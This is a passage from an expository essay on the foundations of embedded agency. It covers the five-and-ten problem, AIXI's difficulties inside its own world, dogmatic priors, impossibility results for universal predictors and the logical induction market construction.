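An agent that uses proofs instead of probabilities doesn't have to divide by anything, but it can fail in a stranger way. Demski and Garrabrant describe a program that searches for proofs of statements of the form "if I take the five I get *x*, and if I take the ten I get *y*". If it finds a proof in which *x* is greater than *y*, it takes the five. If a long search finds no such proof, it takes the ten. The agent receives the value of the bill it takes. If the search is long enough, the agent takes the five, although we would expect it to take the ten.

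The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. If □*P* means "*P* is provable", the theorem is

$$\Box(\Box P \rightarrow P) \rightarrow \Box P$$

If we can prove that a proof of *P* would make *P* true, then we can prove *P*. Let *P* be the statement "if the agent takes the five, it gets 5, and if it takes the ten, it gets 0".

1. Suppose that *P* has a proof.
2. The agent finds the proof, sees that 5 is greater than 0, and takes the five.
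3. The first half of *P* is then true, because the five pays 5.
4. The second half is true too. In logic, an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true, and the agent doesn't take the ten.
5. So a proof of *P* would make *P* true. This argument uses only the source code of the agent and the world, so the agent's own proof system can carry it out.
6. By Löb's theorem, *P* has a proof. The agent finds it and takes the five.

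The agent's proof is valid. Its conclusion, "If I take the ten I get 0", is true, but only because the agent doesn't take the ten. More thinking can't correct the bad choice, since the proof contains no mistake to find.

Demski and Garrabrant admit that they cheated slightly, because their program takes the five when it finds a proof and the ten by default. A fairer program would look for short proofs first and take the bill with the higher proven payoff. It would take the ten here, because a very short proof shows that each bill pays its face value. But we could rewrite the world's program so that it pays the same amounts and is much harder to analyse. The correct proof would then be longer, while the spurious one would stay about the same length, and the agent might find the spurious one first.

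### Why a little uncertainty isn't enough

The agent can make an absurd choice even if, as a common reply holds, no real agent can be certain of its own actions because hardware sometimes fails. The probability of taking the ten is then above zero, so the division works. But suppose the agent would take the ten only if a cosmic ray had scrambled its circuits, and that the repairs would cost $1,000. Given that it takes the ten, it expects to lose $990. Given that it takes the five, it expects to gain $5. So it takes the five, and its belief that it would take the ten only if damaged stays true. The calculation would be the same if the cosmic ray had a probability of one in a billion.

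Uncertainty about the situation doesn't help much either. An agent that is 95% sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can still go through the spurious proof for that case.

A better idea is to make the agent take each action occasionally, at random moments that it can't predict. If it meets the same choice many times, it will learn that taking the ten gets it ten. But the results of a random action may differ from the results of taking that action as a rule. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of an applicant for a security guard job whose interviewer can read the applicant's source code. The interviewer may not foresee or care about a rare random theft, so the applicant would conclude from its experiments that stealing pays, even though an applicant who stole as a matter of policy wouldn't get the job.

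People take the ten. Someone sure of doing so might predict that they would take the five only if they were blind, but this strange prediction does no harm because it is about the worse option. We can also write down the right answer for the agent, since we can see that five pays 5 and ten pays 10. Demski and Garrabrant reply that we do this from outside, after dividing the world into an agent and a world with a hole where the agent goes, and that making this division is most of the difficulty. The five-and-ten problem therefore shows that some natural ways for Emmy to make the division herself don't work, but it leaves open whether there is a correct way.

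### A world that contains AIXI

No program can compute AIXI's choices, so none of its hypotheses describes a world that contains AIXI. Realizability would therefore fail if AIXI were part of its world.

AIXI can still predict some observations of itself. If it looked in a mirror, an environment program could produce the reflection by copying the action it had just received from AIXI. AIXI has difficulty when its percepts depend on what it would do in a situation that hasn't arisen yet, for example because a second AIXI is planning a response to the first.

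AIXI keeps some of its ability to predict when it is inside the world. Demski and Garrabrant compare its hypotheses to experts, which it weights by their record. If one expert is a program 100 bits long, AIXI's total error, on the standard logarithmic measure, is at most 100 bits more than that expert's, even if the world is uncomputable.

Without realizability, a reasoner's beliefs can also fail to settle. A reasoner might consider only two hypotheses about a fair coin, that it lands heads 40% of the time or 60% of the time. Whenever there have been ten more heads than tails, it favours the 60% hypothesis by 58 to 1, and whenever there have been ten more tails than heads, it favours the 40% hypothesis just as strongly. In an endless series of tosses, it will keep swinging between the two. Without realizability, estimates of averages and hidden causes can also be badly wrong, and an agent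 needs these estimates to plan.

Demski and Garrabrant know of no optimality result for AIXI's *actions* that doesn't assume realizability. That leaves open how well AIXI would do in a world that contained it.

### An agent that predicts its own actions

The most direct repair is to let the agent treat its own actions as part of what it has to predict. Researchers usually assumed that this would fail, but Wyeth and Hutter found that nobody seemed to have analysed it in detail. They call the result joint AIXI. It applies the Solomonoff prior *M* to a single sequence in which actions and percepts alternate. If *h* is the history so far, the probability of percept *e* after action *a* is

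$$P(e \mid h, a) = \frac{M(h\,a\,e)}{M(h\,a)}$$

and the agent plans for the highest expected reward using these probabilities. *M* gives every finite sequence some probability, so joint AIXI never divides by zero.

In joint AIXI, the agent's choices are evidence about which environment it is in, unlike in ordinary AIXI, where they can't favor one environment over another because every program receives them as input. Suppose two worlds seem equally likely, and the agent presses left 90% of the time in one and 10% of the time in the other. When joint AIXI considers pressing left, it treats the first world as nine times as likely as the second. Wyeth and Hutter note that this is a form of evidential decision theory, which recommends the action that the agent would consider the best news to learn it had taken.

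Realizability still fails, because none of joint AIXI's hypotheses can compute how it chooses its actions. Wyeth and Hutter found it hard to prove anything useful about the actions, so they considered the worst case, in which an adversary chooses them, and asked whether the agent could still learn to predict the percepts.

The test uses about the simplest possible world, in which each action is a 0 or a 1 and the percept that follows is the same digit. For some infinite sequences of actions, joint AIXI never settles into confidence that the next percept will copy the action, and the probability it gives to the whole series of correct percepts falls towards zero. For ordinary AIXI, that probability stays above a fixed positive number because the copying program is one of its hypotheses.

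The mathematics comes from *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* (Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane, 2011), which considers sequences in which every second bit copies the one before it. The paper remarks that "any child will quickly learn the pattern", but the Solomonoff prior can fail to learn it. Some programs print a few bits and then stop or run forever without printing more, so the prior always leaves some probability that the sequence will end.

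To exploit this, Lattimore and colleagues compute increasingly accurate approximations of the prior. Whenever an approximation gives one of the two possible next bits more than some tiny probability, they add the other bit. Each added bit rules out at least that much probability, so the process must eventually stop adding bits. But a short program can follow the same procedure, print the same string and then run forever without printing anything more. The prior therefore assigns a fairly high probability to the string and a very low one to any continuation of it. By joining many such strings and writing every bit twice, they get a sequence on which the prior repeatedly predicts the end just when it should predict a copy of the previous bit.

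The prior comes to give the wrong bit very little probability, but it can still give a lot to the sequence ending. For example, it might give 30% to the right bit, 0.1% to the wrong one and 69.9% to the sequence ending. If we assume that the sequence continues and rescale the first two numbers to add up to 100%, which is called normalisation, the right bit gets 99.7%. Lattimore and colleagues proved that the normalised prior eventually predicts any bits that follow a computable rule, however irregular the rest of the sequence is. They found this surprising because normalisation had made no difference to the other results in the field.

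Wyeth and Hutter used this to prove that a normalised joint AIXI learns to predict any computable deterministic environment (one where the same history and action always lead to the same percept), whatever actions the adversary chooses. They don't know whether a similar result holds for environments that involve chance, such as one that copies the action only 90% of the time, but they think it unlikely.

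The failure may never happen in practice. No program can produce the harmful action sequences, and joint AIXI, which picks its own actions, may never produce one either. Wyeth and Hutter therefore don't know whether joint AIXI would behave well in reasonable environments. Meulemans and colleagues have a stronger result for agents that predict their own actions. These agents' predictions converge to the truth if the real universe, including the agent, is among their hypotheses. This condition is realizability again, and to meet it Meulemans and colleagues have to use reflective oracles to add hypotheses that AIXI doesn't have.

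### Would AIXI drop an anvil on itself?

Fox's *Anvil Problem* quotes Yudkowsky's prediction that AIXI and a computable approximation would eventually "drop an anvil on their own heads just to see what happens". AIXI explores when it expects the information to be useful. None of its hypotheses allows an event in the world to change how it computes its actions, so it expects to keep choosing the best action whatever happens to its computer.

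AIXI can, however, represent something like death. In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) interpret the probability that the percepts will end as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying. They prove that, for an agent that maximises reward, dying is equivalent to entering a state where the reward is always zero. So AIXI can consider the possibility that its percepts would end after an anvil falls on it, and if rewards are normally positive, it has a reason to avoid that. If every reward is between −1 and 0, death is the best outcome, and Martin and colleagues prove that an agent that knows its environment would then seek it.

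AIXI is also bound to underestimate the danger. Suppose it thinks its world is equally likely to be safe or to carry a 10% risk of death in each cycle, so its initial estimate of the risk is 5%. After it survives 50 cycles, its estimate is about 0.05%, even if the dangerous hypothesis is true. Martin and colleagues proved that AIXI's estimate of the risk on the path it actually follows goes to zero whatever the real risk is. It may still believe that other actions would kill it, so whether it would drop the anvil depends on its prior and experience, not on its definition alone. Normalisation makes the problem worse for joint AIXI by removing the possibility that the percepts will end.

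Hutter has argued that AIXI would not drop the anvil on itself, since people who believed in an immaterial soul mostly stayed alive. One reader replied that people also feel pain, and that those who can't often injure themselves severely.

Wyeth responds to the anvil problem by changing how AIXI handles a history that contains an action it wouldn't have chosen, perhaps because somebody has tampered with its hardware. On the usual definition, AIXI treats that action as an ordinary input to the environment and plans from there, learning nothing about the tampering. Wyeth's version recomputes what it would have chosen at every step. If its camera shows its arm doing something else, it treats the mismatch as a fact about the environment and can learn what causes it.

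Wyeth proved that if the tampering follows a computable rule, this agent gets the same expected reward as ordinary AIXI would in an environment with the tampering built in. The rest of the reply is informal. If engineers interfered with the agent's computer in harmless ways, the agent would notice that physical interference stops its body from carrying out its chosen actions. It should then infer that an anvil would do this permanently.

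*The Problem with AIXI* anticipates this kind of repair and objects that an agent like AIXI could have a perfectly accurate model of its hardware and still not recognise that its software can be damaged or upgraded. Wyeth accepts that the modified agent can't believe its choices depend on its computer, but thinks it can stay safe by learning when its body won't carry out those choices. That may be right for damage, but it is less clear for upgrades, which change the choices themselves. Wyeth could not rule out that an approximate version would mistake its earlier, worse choices for tampering.

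In *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012), Orseau and Ring drop the third assumption. They define a measure of intelligence for an agent that its environment computes and can modify. Wyeth and Hutter think this approach captures all the problems of being embedded, but doubt that so few assumptions can yield a useful theory of intelligence.

### Would AIXI decide that its choices don't matter?

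The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano describes a different failure in *AIXI and Existential Despair*. In his example, an approximation to AIXI runs on a computer in an indestructible box, with one wire for input and one for output. It has worked out the laws of physics and the universe's initial state. Two hypotheses now predict its percepts perfectly. In the "control" hypothesis, the agent's choices set the signal on the output wire, and physics determines everything else. In the "bystander" hypothesis, physics determines everything, including what the agent's computer does, and the choices that the agent feeds into the hypothesis have no effect.

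Christiano supposes that it takes 10,000 bits to specify how the choices take over the output wire. The bystander hypothesis doesn't need those bits, so its weight is 2^10,000 times greater. But it predicts the same reward whatever the agent does, so it has no effect on which action looks best. The control hypothesis might then determine which action the agent takes, and the agent would behave normally.

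Christiano thinks that other hypotheses would interfere. One might be the bystander hypothesis with the exception that the agent gets a large reward if it ever outputs a certain string of 19 digits. If the exception took 100 bits to describe, this hypothesis would still be 9,900 bits shorter than the control hypothesis. The agent would try the string, get nothing and move on to another equally arbitrary hypothesis, so its behaviour would be erratic.

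Wyeth answers that AIXI doesn't work like this, because Hutter gave environment programs the agent's actions as an input. As long as the agent's body does what the agent chose, a program that reads the choice from its input is simpler than one that simulates the computer that made it. This argument is convincing for simple worlds, such as one that sends the agent's outputs straight back as percepts, but less so if the program already simulates all of physics, as Christiano assumes. That simulation produces the computer's outputs anyway, so the program needs extra bits to replace them with the actions from its input.

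Wyeth also expects the arbitrary hypotheses to cancel out. For every program that rewards a certain string, another punishes it. But the two cancel exactly only if they have the same weight, and if the rewarding program is one bit shorter, it counts for twice as much. Christiano called it "outlandishly unlikely" that everything would cancel, but neither he nor Wyeth has a proof.

Christiano also saw how an approximate agent might avoid this problem. Such an agent can't simulate a universe that contains itself, so it can't check most of the bystander hypothesis's predictions about the output wire. It can easily check the control hypothesis, so it might go on believing that it is in control. But Christiano thought it unwise to rely on an agent's failure to realise something, especially if the agent could watch its own hardware at work.

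### What has been proved

Wyeth and Hutter began their investigation because Wyeth could find no solid formal proof that AIXI can't work as an embedded agent. Their work has only partly filled the gap.

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| None of AIXI's hypotheses is a world that contains AIXI | Proved |
| Knowing its own code can lead an agent to take the five | Proved for certain agents that search for proofs, but not for AIXI |
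| Joint AIXI can fail to learn a trivial world | Proved if an adversary picks its actions |
| Joint AIXI fails when it picks its own actions | Unknown |
| AIXI would destroy its own hardware out of curiosity | Argued informally |
| AIXI would behave erratically because it doubted its own influence | Argued informally |

Leike and Hutter showed that even when AIXI is outside the world, how well it does depends on the choice of universal computer. A general proof that AIXI fails inside the world would need a standard for how well an agent there could have done, and no theory of embedded agency has yet supplied one.

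## Do mathematical limits rule out a best possible reasoner?

Alexei plays his game from outside it, so he never faces the five-and-ten problem or a falling anvil, but some theorems limit him too. The simplest apply to a reasoner that only predicts the next digit of a sequence. If theorems like these ruled out an ideal for Alexei, there would be little hope of finding one for Emmy.

### How to defeat any predictor

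The philosopher Hilary Putnam published the best-known argument of this kind in 1963. He was arguing against Rudolf Carnap's attempt to define exactly how strongly any evidence supports a prediction. Putnam thought such a definition would amount to a design for a "cleverest possible" learning machine. Such a machine should be computable and should eventually detect every pattern that a program can produce, but no machine can meet both requirements.

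For any computable predictor that gives a probability for the next digit in a sequence of 0s and 1s, we can write a program that generates a sequence it predicts badly. At each step, the program runs the predictor and prints the digit with the lower predicted probability, or 0 if there is a tie. The resulting sequence is computable, but the predictor never gives more than a 50% chance to the digit that comes next.

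We can try this on a simple predictor, Laplace's rule of succession. After *n* digits, of which *k* were 1s, it gives the next digit a probability of (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2) of being a 1. We can measure its errors by log loss, which is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the digit that came. The loss is 1 bit if that probability was 50%, 2 bits if it was 25%, and zero if it was 100%.

| Digits so far | Chance of a 1 | Next digit | Loss in bits |
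|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0 | 1/3 | 1 | 1.58 |
| 01 | 1/2 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 010 | 2/5 | 1 | 1.32 |
| 0101 | 1/2 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 01010 | 3/7 | 1 | 1.22 |

The sequence alternates between 0 and 1. After 100 digits, Laplace's rule has lost 103 bits. Giving both digits an equal chance every time would have lost 100 bits, and predicting the alternation with certainty would have lost none. A better predictor would detect the alternation, but its own contrarian program would print a different and less obvious sequence. Every predictor loses at least one bit per digit on the sequence its contrarian program prints.

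The statistician Philip Dawid drew a similar conclusion in 1985, in a comment on a paper by David Oakes. He pointed out that every forecasting system is miscalibrated on some sequences, meaning that its stated chances don't match how often the predicted events happen (recounted in Shane Legg's 2006 paper *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*). In the table, for example, a 1 comes every time Laplace's rule gives it less than an even chance.

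Carnap replied to Putnam that a learning machine need not detect every computable pattern. Putnam's example was a law that the objects at prime-numbered positions are red, and Carnap said no physicist would take such a law seriously. Carnap would have considered only laws in which each digit depends on a fixed number of digits just before it. A computable predictor can learn all the patterns of that kind, so its contrarian sequence has to be of some other kind. The restriction therefore avoids Putnam's argument, but it also means that the machine is no longer universal.

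### Is there a way around the argument?

Putnam believed that scientists have a method that can eventually settle on any computable pattern, as long as someone proposes the true hypothesis. They wait for people to propose hypotheses and use the first one that fits the data. In *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine* (2018), the philosopher Tom Sterkenburg replies that this method relies on an outside supply of hypotheses. No program can list all the computable hypotheses and nothing else, so if the supply is part of the method, the method either isn't computable or misses some patterns. A Bayesian with the same outside supply would do just as well.

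Sterkenburg therefore distinguishes a general recipe for building methods from the methods themselves. For every computable pattern, the Bayesian recipe can produce a computable method that learns it, but no single computable method learns all such patterns.

Solomonoff's prior learns them all but isn't computable. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, asks whether it could still be the best method in another sense, which is that it succeeds whenever any method does. The case for this starts with a short proof. Suppose we mix many predictors *p*ᵢ, each with a weight *w*ᵢ, into one predictor ξ. For any string *x*,

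$$\xi(x)=\sum_j w_j\,p_j(x)\;\ge\;w_i\,p_i(x),\quad\text{so}\quad \text{Loss}_\xi(x)\le \text{Loss}_i(x)+\log_2\frac{1}{w_i}$$

The bound holds for every sequence, whatever produced it. A 100-bit program has a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, so by this bound AIXI's total error is at most 100 bits more than the program's.

But the mixture can be the best possible method only if it is a possible method. A mixture of all computable predictors isn't computable, because if it were, a contrarian program would defeat it. Solomonoff and Leonid Levin widened the class to include programs that may stop printing. A mixture over this wider class belongs to the class, and a program can approximate its probability for any string through estimates that only rise.

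But a prediction is one such probability divided by another, and both estimates can rise. They might go from 0.2/0.4 to 0.3/0.4 and then to 0.3/0.6, which moves the prediction from 50% to 75% and back to 50%. We know only that it settles eventually. If we count every predictor with this weaker property as a possible method, Putnam's argument applies to the new class too. Sterkenburg shows that the same is true at each higher level in the standard hierarchy of uncomputability, and concludes that there can be no universal learning machine.

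This conclusion has an exception if the oracle, the imaginary device that supplies the uncomputable answers, can answer at random. A reflective oracle answers questions about programs that may themselves consult it. For example, a program could ask the oracle whether the program itself is more likely to print a 1 than a 0, then print 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Any fixed answer would be wrong. If the oracle says yes half the time, the program prints a 1 half the time, and neither answer is wrong. The program no longer defeats a predictor that gives it a 50% chance of printing a 1, because no predictor could do better. Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, explains that the class of programs with access to such an oracle contains its own optimal predictor, whose forecasts can be computed using the oracle. No computer could serve as the oracle, so Putnam's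 original result still holds.

Solomonoff's prior could still be a standard for real methods to approach, even if no machine can meet it. Sterkenburg doubts that this gives researchers much guidance, because for any computable predictor, we can choose a universal computer and limits on computation that make it count as an approximation to Solomonoff's. Every computable approximation also loses the ability to learn all computable sequences, which was the reason for choosing the standard. These objections are stronger against the prior as practical advice than as a definition. Perfect play in chess is also well defined, though knowing that it exists doesn't help a beginner. Unlike perfect play, however, Solomonoff's prior depends on which universal computer we choose.

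### Powerful predictors are long

A more modest goal is a computable predictor that learns all *fairly simple* sequences. Legg measures a sequence's complexity by the length of the shortest program that prints it, and counts a sequence as learned once the predictor has stopped making mistakes. The predictor can have as much time and data as it needs.

Legg proved that a predictor that learns every sequence of complexity up to *n* must be at least about *n* bits long. The contrarian program consists of the predictor and a few extra instructions, so the sequence it generates, which the predictor fails to learn, is at most slightly more complex than the predictor. If the predictor is 1,000 bits long and the instructions take 50, the predictor fails on some sequence of complexity 1,050 or less.

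Predictors of roughly the minimum length exist. Legg describes one with a built-in number, *h*, which is how many programs of up to *n* bits print forever. The predictor runs all the programs of up to *n* bits side by side until *h* of them have printed one more digit than it has seen. It then copies the next digit from one that agrees with the digits so far. After enough digits, only the *h* endless programs get that far, and the predictor copies the right one from then on.

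But Legg also proved that, for large *n*, nobody can prove that a particular predictor learns all these sequences. Suppose such a proof existed for *n* = 1,000,000, in a formal system that proves no falsehoods. We could write a program that searches through all possible proofs until it finds one like this, then prints the predictor. The program might take 10,000 bits, plus about 30 to specify the number one million. It would therefore describe the predictor in about 10,030 bits, which is impossible because any predictor that learns all these sequences needs about a million. So no such proof exists. Legg estimates that the problem starts when *n* is around 1,000.

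Legg's recipe works if *h* is correct, but for large *n* we can't prove which value of *h* is correct.

Legg concludes that there is no elegant theory of prediction that is both highly general and computable, and extends this to agents, since an agent has to predict its rewards. Solomonoff's definition of ideal prediction is short, but no short program can do most of what it does. This counts against the hope that a short definition of the ideal will lead to a short program that comes close to it in every case.

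The difficulty comes entirely from sequences that take extremely long to compute. Legg proved that one short predictor can learn every sequence for which some program prints the *n*th digit in fewer than 2ⁿ steps once *n* is large enough. After seeing *n* digits, the predictor runs every program of up to *n* bits for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps and copies the next digit from the first one that matches the digits so far. After 20 digits, it runs about two million programs for about two million steps each. The contrarian program isn't a counterexample because it has to run the predictor, which takes longer than the limit allows.

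A simple universal predictor is therefore possible if it has far more computing power than the world it predicts. But Emmy's world is bigger than she is, so it has room for a machine that runs a copy of her and does whatever she considers less likely. The theorem doesn't establish whether she will ever meet such a machine, which depends on what her world is like.

### A prior that forbids experiments

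Agents have a further problem with their prior beliefs. Solomonoff priors based on different universal computers assign any string probabilities that differ by at most a constant factor. *Realism about the external world* (2026) explains that researchers therefore prove only theorems that hold for every universal computer. The constant can be huge, and Young (2026), in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, notes that a poor enough choice of computer makes the bound on the total error arbitrarily large. But the bound is finite for any computable sequence, because a predictor sees the next digit whatever it predicted.

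An agent sees only the results of what it does. The prior that Leike and Hutter used to make AIXI follow an arbitrary policy takes advantage of this. They call it dogmatic. Suppose that a left button pays 0.3 per cycle and a right button would pay 1, the highest possible reward. We start with any universal prior and mix it with a "hell" environment, which makes the same predictions until the agent presses right and then pays 0 forever. In Leike and Hutter's construction, the two have weights in the ratio 1 to ε, with the larger weight on hell. If ε is 0.01, the average rewards per cycle look like this:

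| Agent's choice | In the hell environment (99%) | Under the original prior (1%) | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep pressing left | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Press right | 0 | At most 1 | At most 0.01 |

So AIXI presses left. The result is the same in both cases, so the weights stay at 99% and 1%, and AIXI collects 0.3 forever when it could have had 1.

Leike and Hutter acknowledge that such a prior is unnatural, but they found it hard to define a natural one. We could require that programs be easy to translate between an ordinary universal computer and the strange one, but this wouldn't exclude the strange one if the policy is simple. Translating programs for the strange computer takes only 7 extra bits when ε is 0.01, and the reverse translation is also short for a policy like "always press left". This rule also requires someone to choose the ordinary computer. Markus Müller tried to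 rank universal computers by how easily the others simulate them, and proved that his method gives no stable ranking. Averaging over all universal computers doesn't help either. Young proved that the possible averages are exactly the same set of priors we started with, so choosing the weights is just another way to choose a prior.

Leike and Hutter also constructed an "indifference" prior for an agent that lives for *m* cycles. Every program in the prior's language starts with *m* extra bits that determine, cycle by cycle, whether to swap the two buttons. All swap patterns are equally likely, so every series of presses has the same expected reward. Every policy is therefore optimal, and AIXI's actions depend only on how it breaks ties. A third bad prior, in Leike's thesis *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), stops a computable approximation of AIXI from taking any action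 at all.

Wyeth considers these results natural and not a real obstacle to the theory. A concept can be simpler in one language than in another, so the choice of a universal computer always encodes some knowledge. An agent that is 99% sure a button leads to permanent disaster is right not to press it. AIXI also learns to predict the results of its own behaviour, so we can correct its mistakes by giving it a suitable history instead of letting it explore. In the example, if an engineer pressed the right button once and the reward was 1, AIXI would immediately rule out the hell environment.

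This is a good defence of what AIXI does given its beliefs, but it also means accepting that the definition doesn't pick out one best agent until someone supplies the knowledge. The theory doesn't rank a well-informed prior above a dogmatic one, and only someone who knows about the buttons can tell them apart.

### When one press decides everything

Sometimes the right button really is a trap. Imagine two worlds in which the agent's first press decides all its future rewards:

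| World | If the first press is left | If the first press is right |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 forever | 0 forever |
| B | 0 forever | 1 forever |

Before the first press, the agent has no evidence about which world it is in, so no agent can get the highest possible reward in every environment, even with unlimited computing power. Leike and Hutter also used a world like A to criticise the Legg–Hutter intelligence score. If the prior gives A a weight of 99.9%, every policy that starts by pressing left scores above 0.999 and every other policy scores below 0.001. Giving that weight to B instead reverses the ranking.

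Worlds like these also make every policy Pareto optimal, even that of an agent that never acts. A rival that does better in some environment must act at some point. Another environment reproduces events up to that point, then gives reward 1 forever if the agent does nothing and 0 forever if it acts. The idle agent does better there, so the rival isn't at least as good in every environment. The proof works even for uncomputable policies, because the environment's program only needs to contain one finite history and the action to reward after it.

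An agent that explored more would overcome its dogmatic prior. Meulemans and colleagues mention Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks an environment at random, according to its current beliefs, and acts for a while as if that environment were the true one. With the dogmatic prior, such an agent would eventually act on the 1% and discover that the right button gives more reward. But if the button were a trap, pressing it would ruin the agent. Leike and Hutter similarly criticize BayesExp, the agent that learns to act well on average over time, because it has to take actions that it knows will very probably be extremely harmful or dangerous.

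This dilemma does not arise in worlds where the agent can recover from any mistake. Leike and Hutter note that in one well-studied class of these worlds, a Bayesian agent that looks further and further ahead comes to act optimally.

All of these problems arise even for an agent that isn't embedded in its world. The agent has fixed input and output channels, nothing can damage it, and the true environment is among its hypotheses. Moving Emmy outside her world would remove her problems with self-reference, but she would still need a prior and have to worry about traps.

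### Norton's rejection of universal rules

In *There Are No Universal Rules for Induction*, the philosopher John Norton (2010) goes further, arguing that no rule of induction works for every subject. On his "material theory of induction", facts about a particular subject justify our inferences about it.

Norton discusses how to continue the sequence 1, 3, 5, 7. The numbers alone don't determine what comes next. But suppose they are the distances an object falls in successive units of time, and that the ratios between the distances would be the same for any other unit, as Galileo assumed. If we double the unit, the distances become 1 + 3 = 4 and 5 + 7 = 12, which are again in the ratio 1 to 3. Only one law that starts with 1 and 3 has this property for all units, and the next number it gives after 7 is 9. A fact about falling objects justifies this prediction. A general preference for simple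 sequences would also give 9, but Norton wouldn't count that as the justification.

A Bayesian can reply with Sterkenburg's distinction between a recipe and a method. Norton is right that every usable method relies on assumptions that hold only in some places, and Sterkenburg says much the same about machine learning. But a Bayesian can put Galileo's assumption into the prior and then update by the same rule as everyone else, so the recipe stays the same even though the facts differ from subject to subject. Norton would not accept this, because he thinks probabilities are the wrong tool for some physical systems, whose laws allow several outcomes without making any of them more or less likely.

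Critics object that the facts behind an inference also need support, which would have to come from earlier inferences, and so on without end. Norton answers that this regress is a problem only for people who try to justify rules with more rules. Either way, Wyeth concedes much of Norton's view in defending AIXI, because if the choice of a universal computer encodes knowledge, then whether AIXI reasons well in our world depends partly on facts about our world.

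### Which standards are left?

The theorems rule out standards of ideal reasoning that are meant to hold everywhere and for every choice of language. They still allow standards defined relative to a class of rivals or environments, a prior, or a limit on resources.

| Standard | Can anything meet it? |
|---|---|
| The highest reward in every computable environment | No, because some environments have opposite traps |
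| Learning every computable sequence with a computable method | No, because of the contrarian program |
| Being the best agent whichever universal computer sets the weights | No, because the best agent for one can be nearly the worst for another |
| Pareto optimality over all computable environments | Yes, but every policy meets it |
| Losing at most a fixed amount more than any predictor in a given class | Yes, a mixture of the class does |
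| The highest expected reward under a given prior | Yes, AIXI does for Solomonoff's |
| Learning every sequence that stays within a time limit | Yes, if the predictor can exceed the limit |
| Being the best program that a given machine can run in a given class of environments | Yes, if we fix how to score programs, because only finitely many fit on the machine |

Logical inductors avoid Putnam's argument much as the predictor with extra time does, since they only have to withstand betting strategies that run faster than they do. Bounded optimality, the last standard in the table, is the only one that accounts for the agent's own hardware. All the standards that the theorems don't rule out are exact, so the theorems don't refute realism about rationality in general, though they do refute the version in which logic and mathematics alone determine what the best reasoner would believe.

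## Is logical induction an exact standard for a limited reasoner?

Legg's short predictor learns every pattern that takes much less time to compute than the predictor uses, but it only predicts the next digit of a sequence. Emmy needs opinions on many kinds of questions that she could settle with enough time to think, such as what a long program will print, whether a plan has a flaw, or what she will believe tomorrow. In 2016, Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues at MIRI proposed an exact standard for such opinions and found a program that meets it.

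### Uncertainty that thinking could remove

You might not know what a computer program will print because someone chose its input by tossing a coin you didn't see. Or you might know both the program and its input, but not have had time to work out the result. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) calls the second case logical uncertainty. You can reduce it by thinking, without observing anything new.

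Standard probability theory does not allow for logical uncertainty. Let φ be the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If φ is true, it is true in every logically possible world, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies it. The laws of probability require you to be at least as sure of a claim as of anything that implies it. So if φ is true, a perfect Bayesian must be as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2, however long the digit takes to compute. The statistician I. J. Good had recognised the problem by 1950. Some later proposals applied the rule only after somebody had proved the implication, but they left open what probability to give φ before then.

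### Prices for sentences

Garrabrant and colleagues treat a reasoner's probabilities as prices in a stock market. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 30 cents means a probability of 30%. Each day the reasoner publishes new prices, and a slow theorem prover publishes more theorems. Traders are programs that read the prices and buy or sell shares. Each trader must run in polynomial time, which means the number of steps it takes on day *n* can't exceed some fixed power of *n*.

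Suppose the reasoner prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents every day, a trader buys one share every day, and the theorem prover outputs a proof on day 4. Until then, worlds in which the sentence is false count as possible.

| Day | Proved yet? | Total paid | Shares held | Net worth, worst case | Net worth, best case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | $0.50 | 1 | −$0.50 | $0.50 |
| 2 | No | $1.00 | 2 | −$1.00 | $1.00 |
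| 3 | No | $1.50 | 3 | −$1.50 | $1.50 |
| 4 | Yes | $2.00 | 4 | $2.00 | $2.00 |
| 5 | Yes | $2.50 | 5 | $2.50 | $2.50 |
| 100 | Yes | $50.00 | 100 | $50.00 | $50.00 |

The trader's net worth is never below −$1.50 in any world that is still possible, and it eventually rises without limit. A trader who can do this exploits the market. More formally, let *W*(*T*₁ + … + *Tₙ*) be the value, in world *W*, of all the trader's cash and shares after day *n*. The trader exploits the market if the set

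$$\{\,W(T_1+\dots+T_n)\;:\;n\ge 1,\;W\text{ is still possible on day }n\,\}$$

has a lower bound but no upper bound. A logical inductor is a computable series of prices that no polynomial-time trader exploits.

Because the definition considers every possible world, traders can profit even from sentences that nobody can prove or refute. Suppose a trader buys 10 shares in φ at 20 cents each and 10 in ψ at 30 cents each, for a total of $5. If the theorem prover then publishes "φ or ψ", the shares are worth at least $10 in every remaining world, even if neither sentence has a proof. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) contrasts this with a simpler market in which a share pays out only when somebody proves the sentence. Prices in that market would measure provability, so an unprovable sentence and its negation could both be worth nothing, whereas in a logical inductor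 their prices approach a total of $1.

The criterion relaxes a standard that Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti used to argue for probability theory. They held that rational degrees of belief are those that no bookmaker can turn into a certain loss. A bookmaker who knows one more mathematical fact than you do can always arrange such a loss, so their standard requires you to know all of mathematics. The criterion requires only that you can't lose an unlimited amount to an efficient bookmaker who risks a limited amount.

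### Building a market that no trader can beat

Garrabrant and colleagues construct a logical inductor by combining all polynomial-time traders into a single firm and choosing prices that the firm can't exploit.

1. List every pair of a program and a polynomial, and stop the program on any day when it runs for longer than the polynomial allows. Every polynomial-time trader appears somewhere on this list.
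2. For each trader and each whole number of dollars *b*, make a copy of the trader that scales down its orders so that it can't lose more than *b* dollars in any possible world.
3. Give the copy of trader *k* with budget *b* a weight of 2 to the power −(*k* + *b*), and add up the weighted orders. These are the firm's orders. Even if every copy loses its whole budget, the firm loses only $2.
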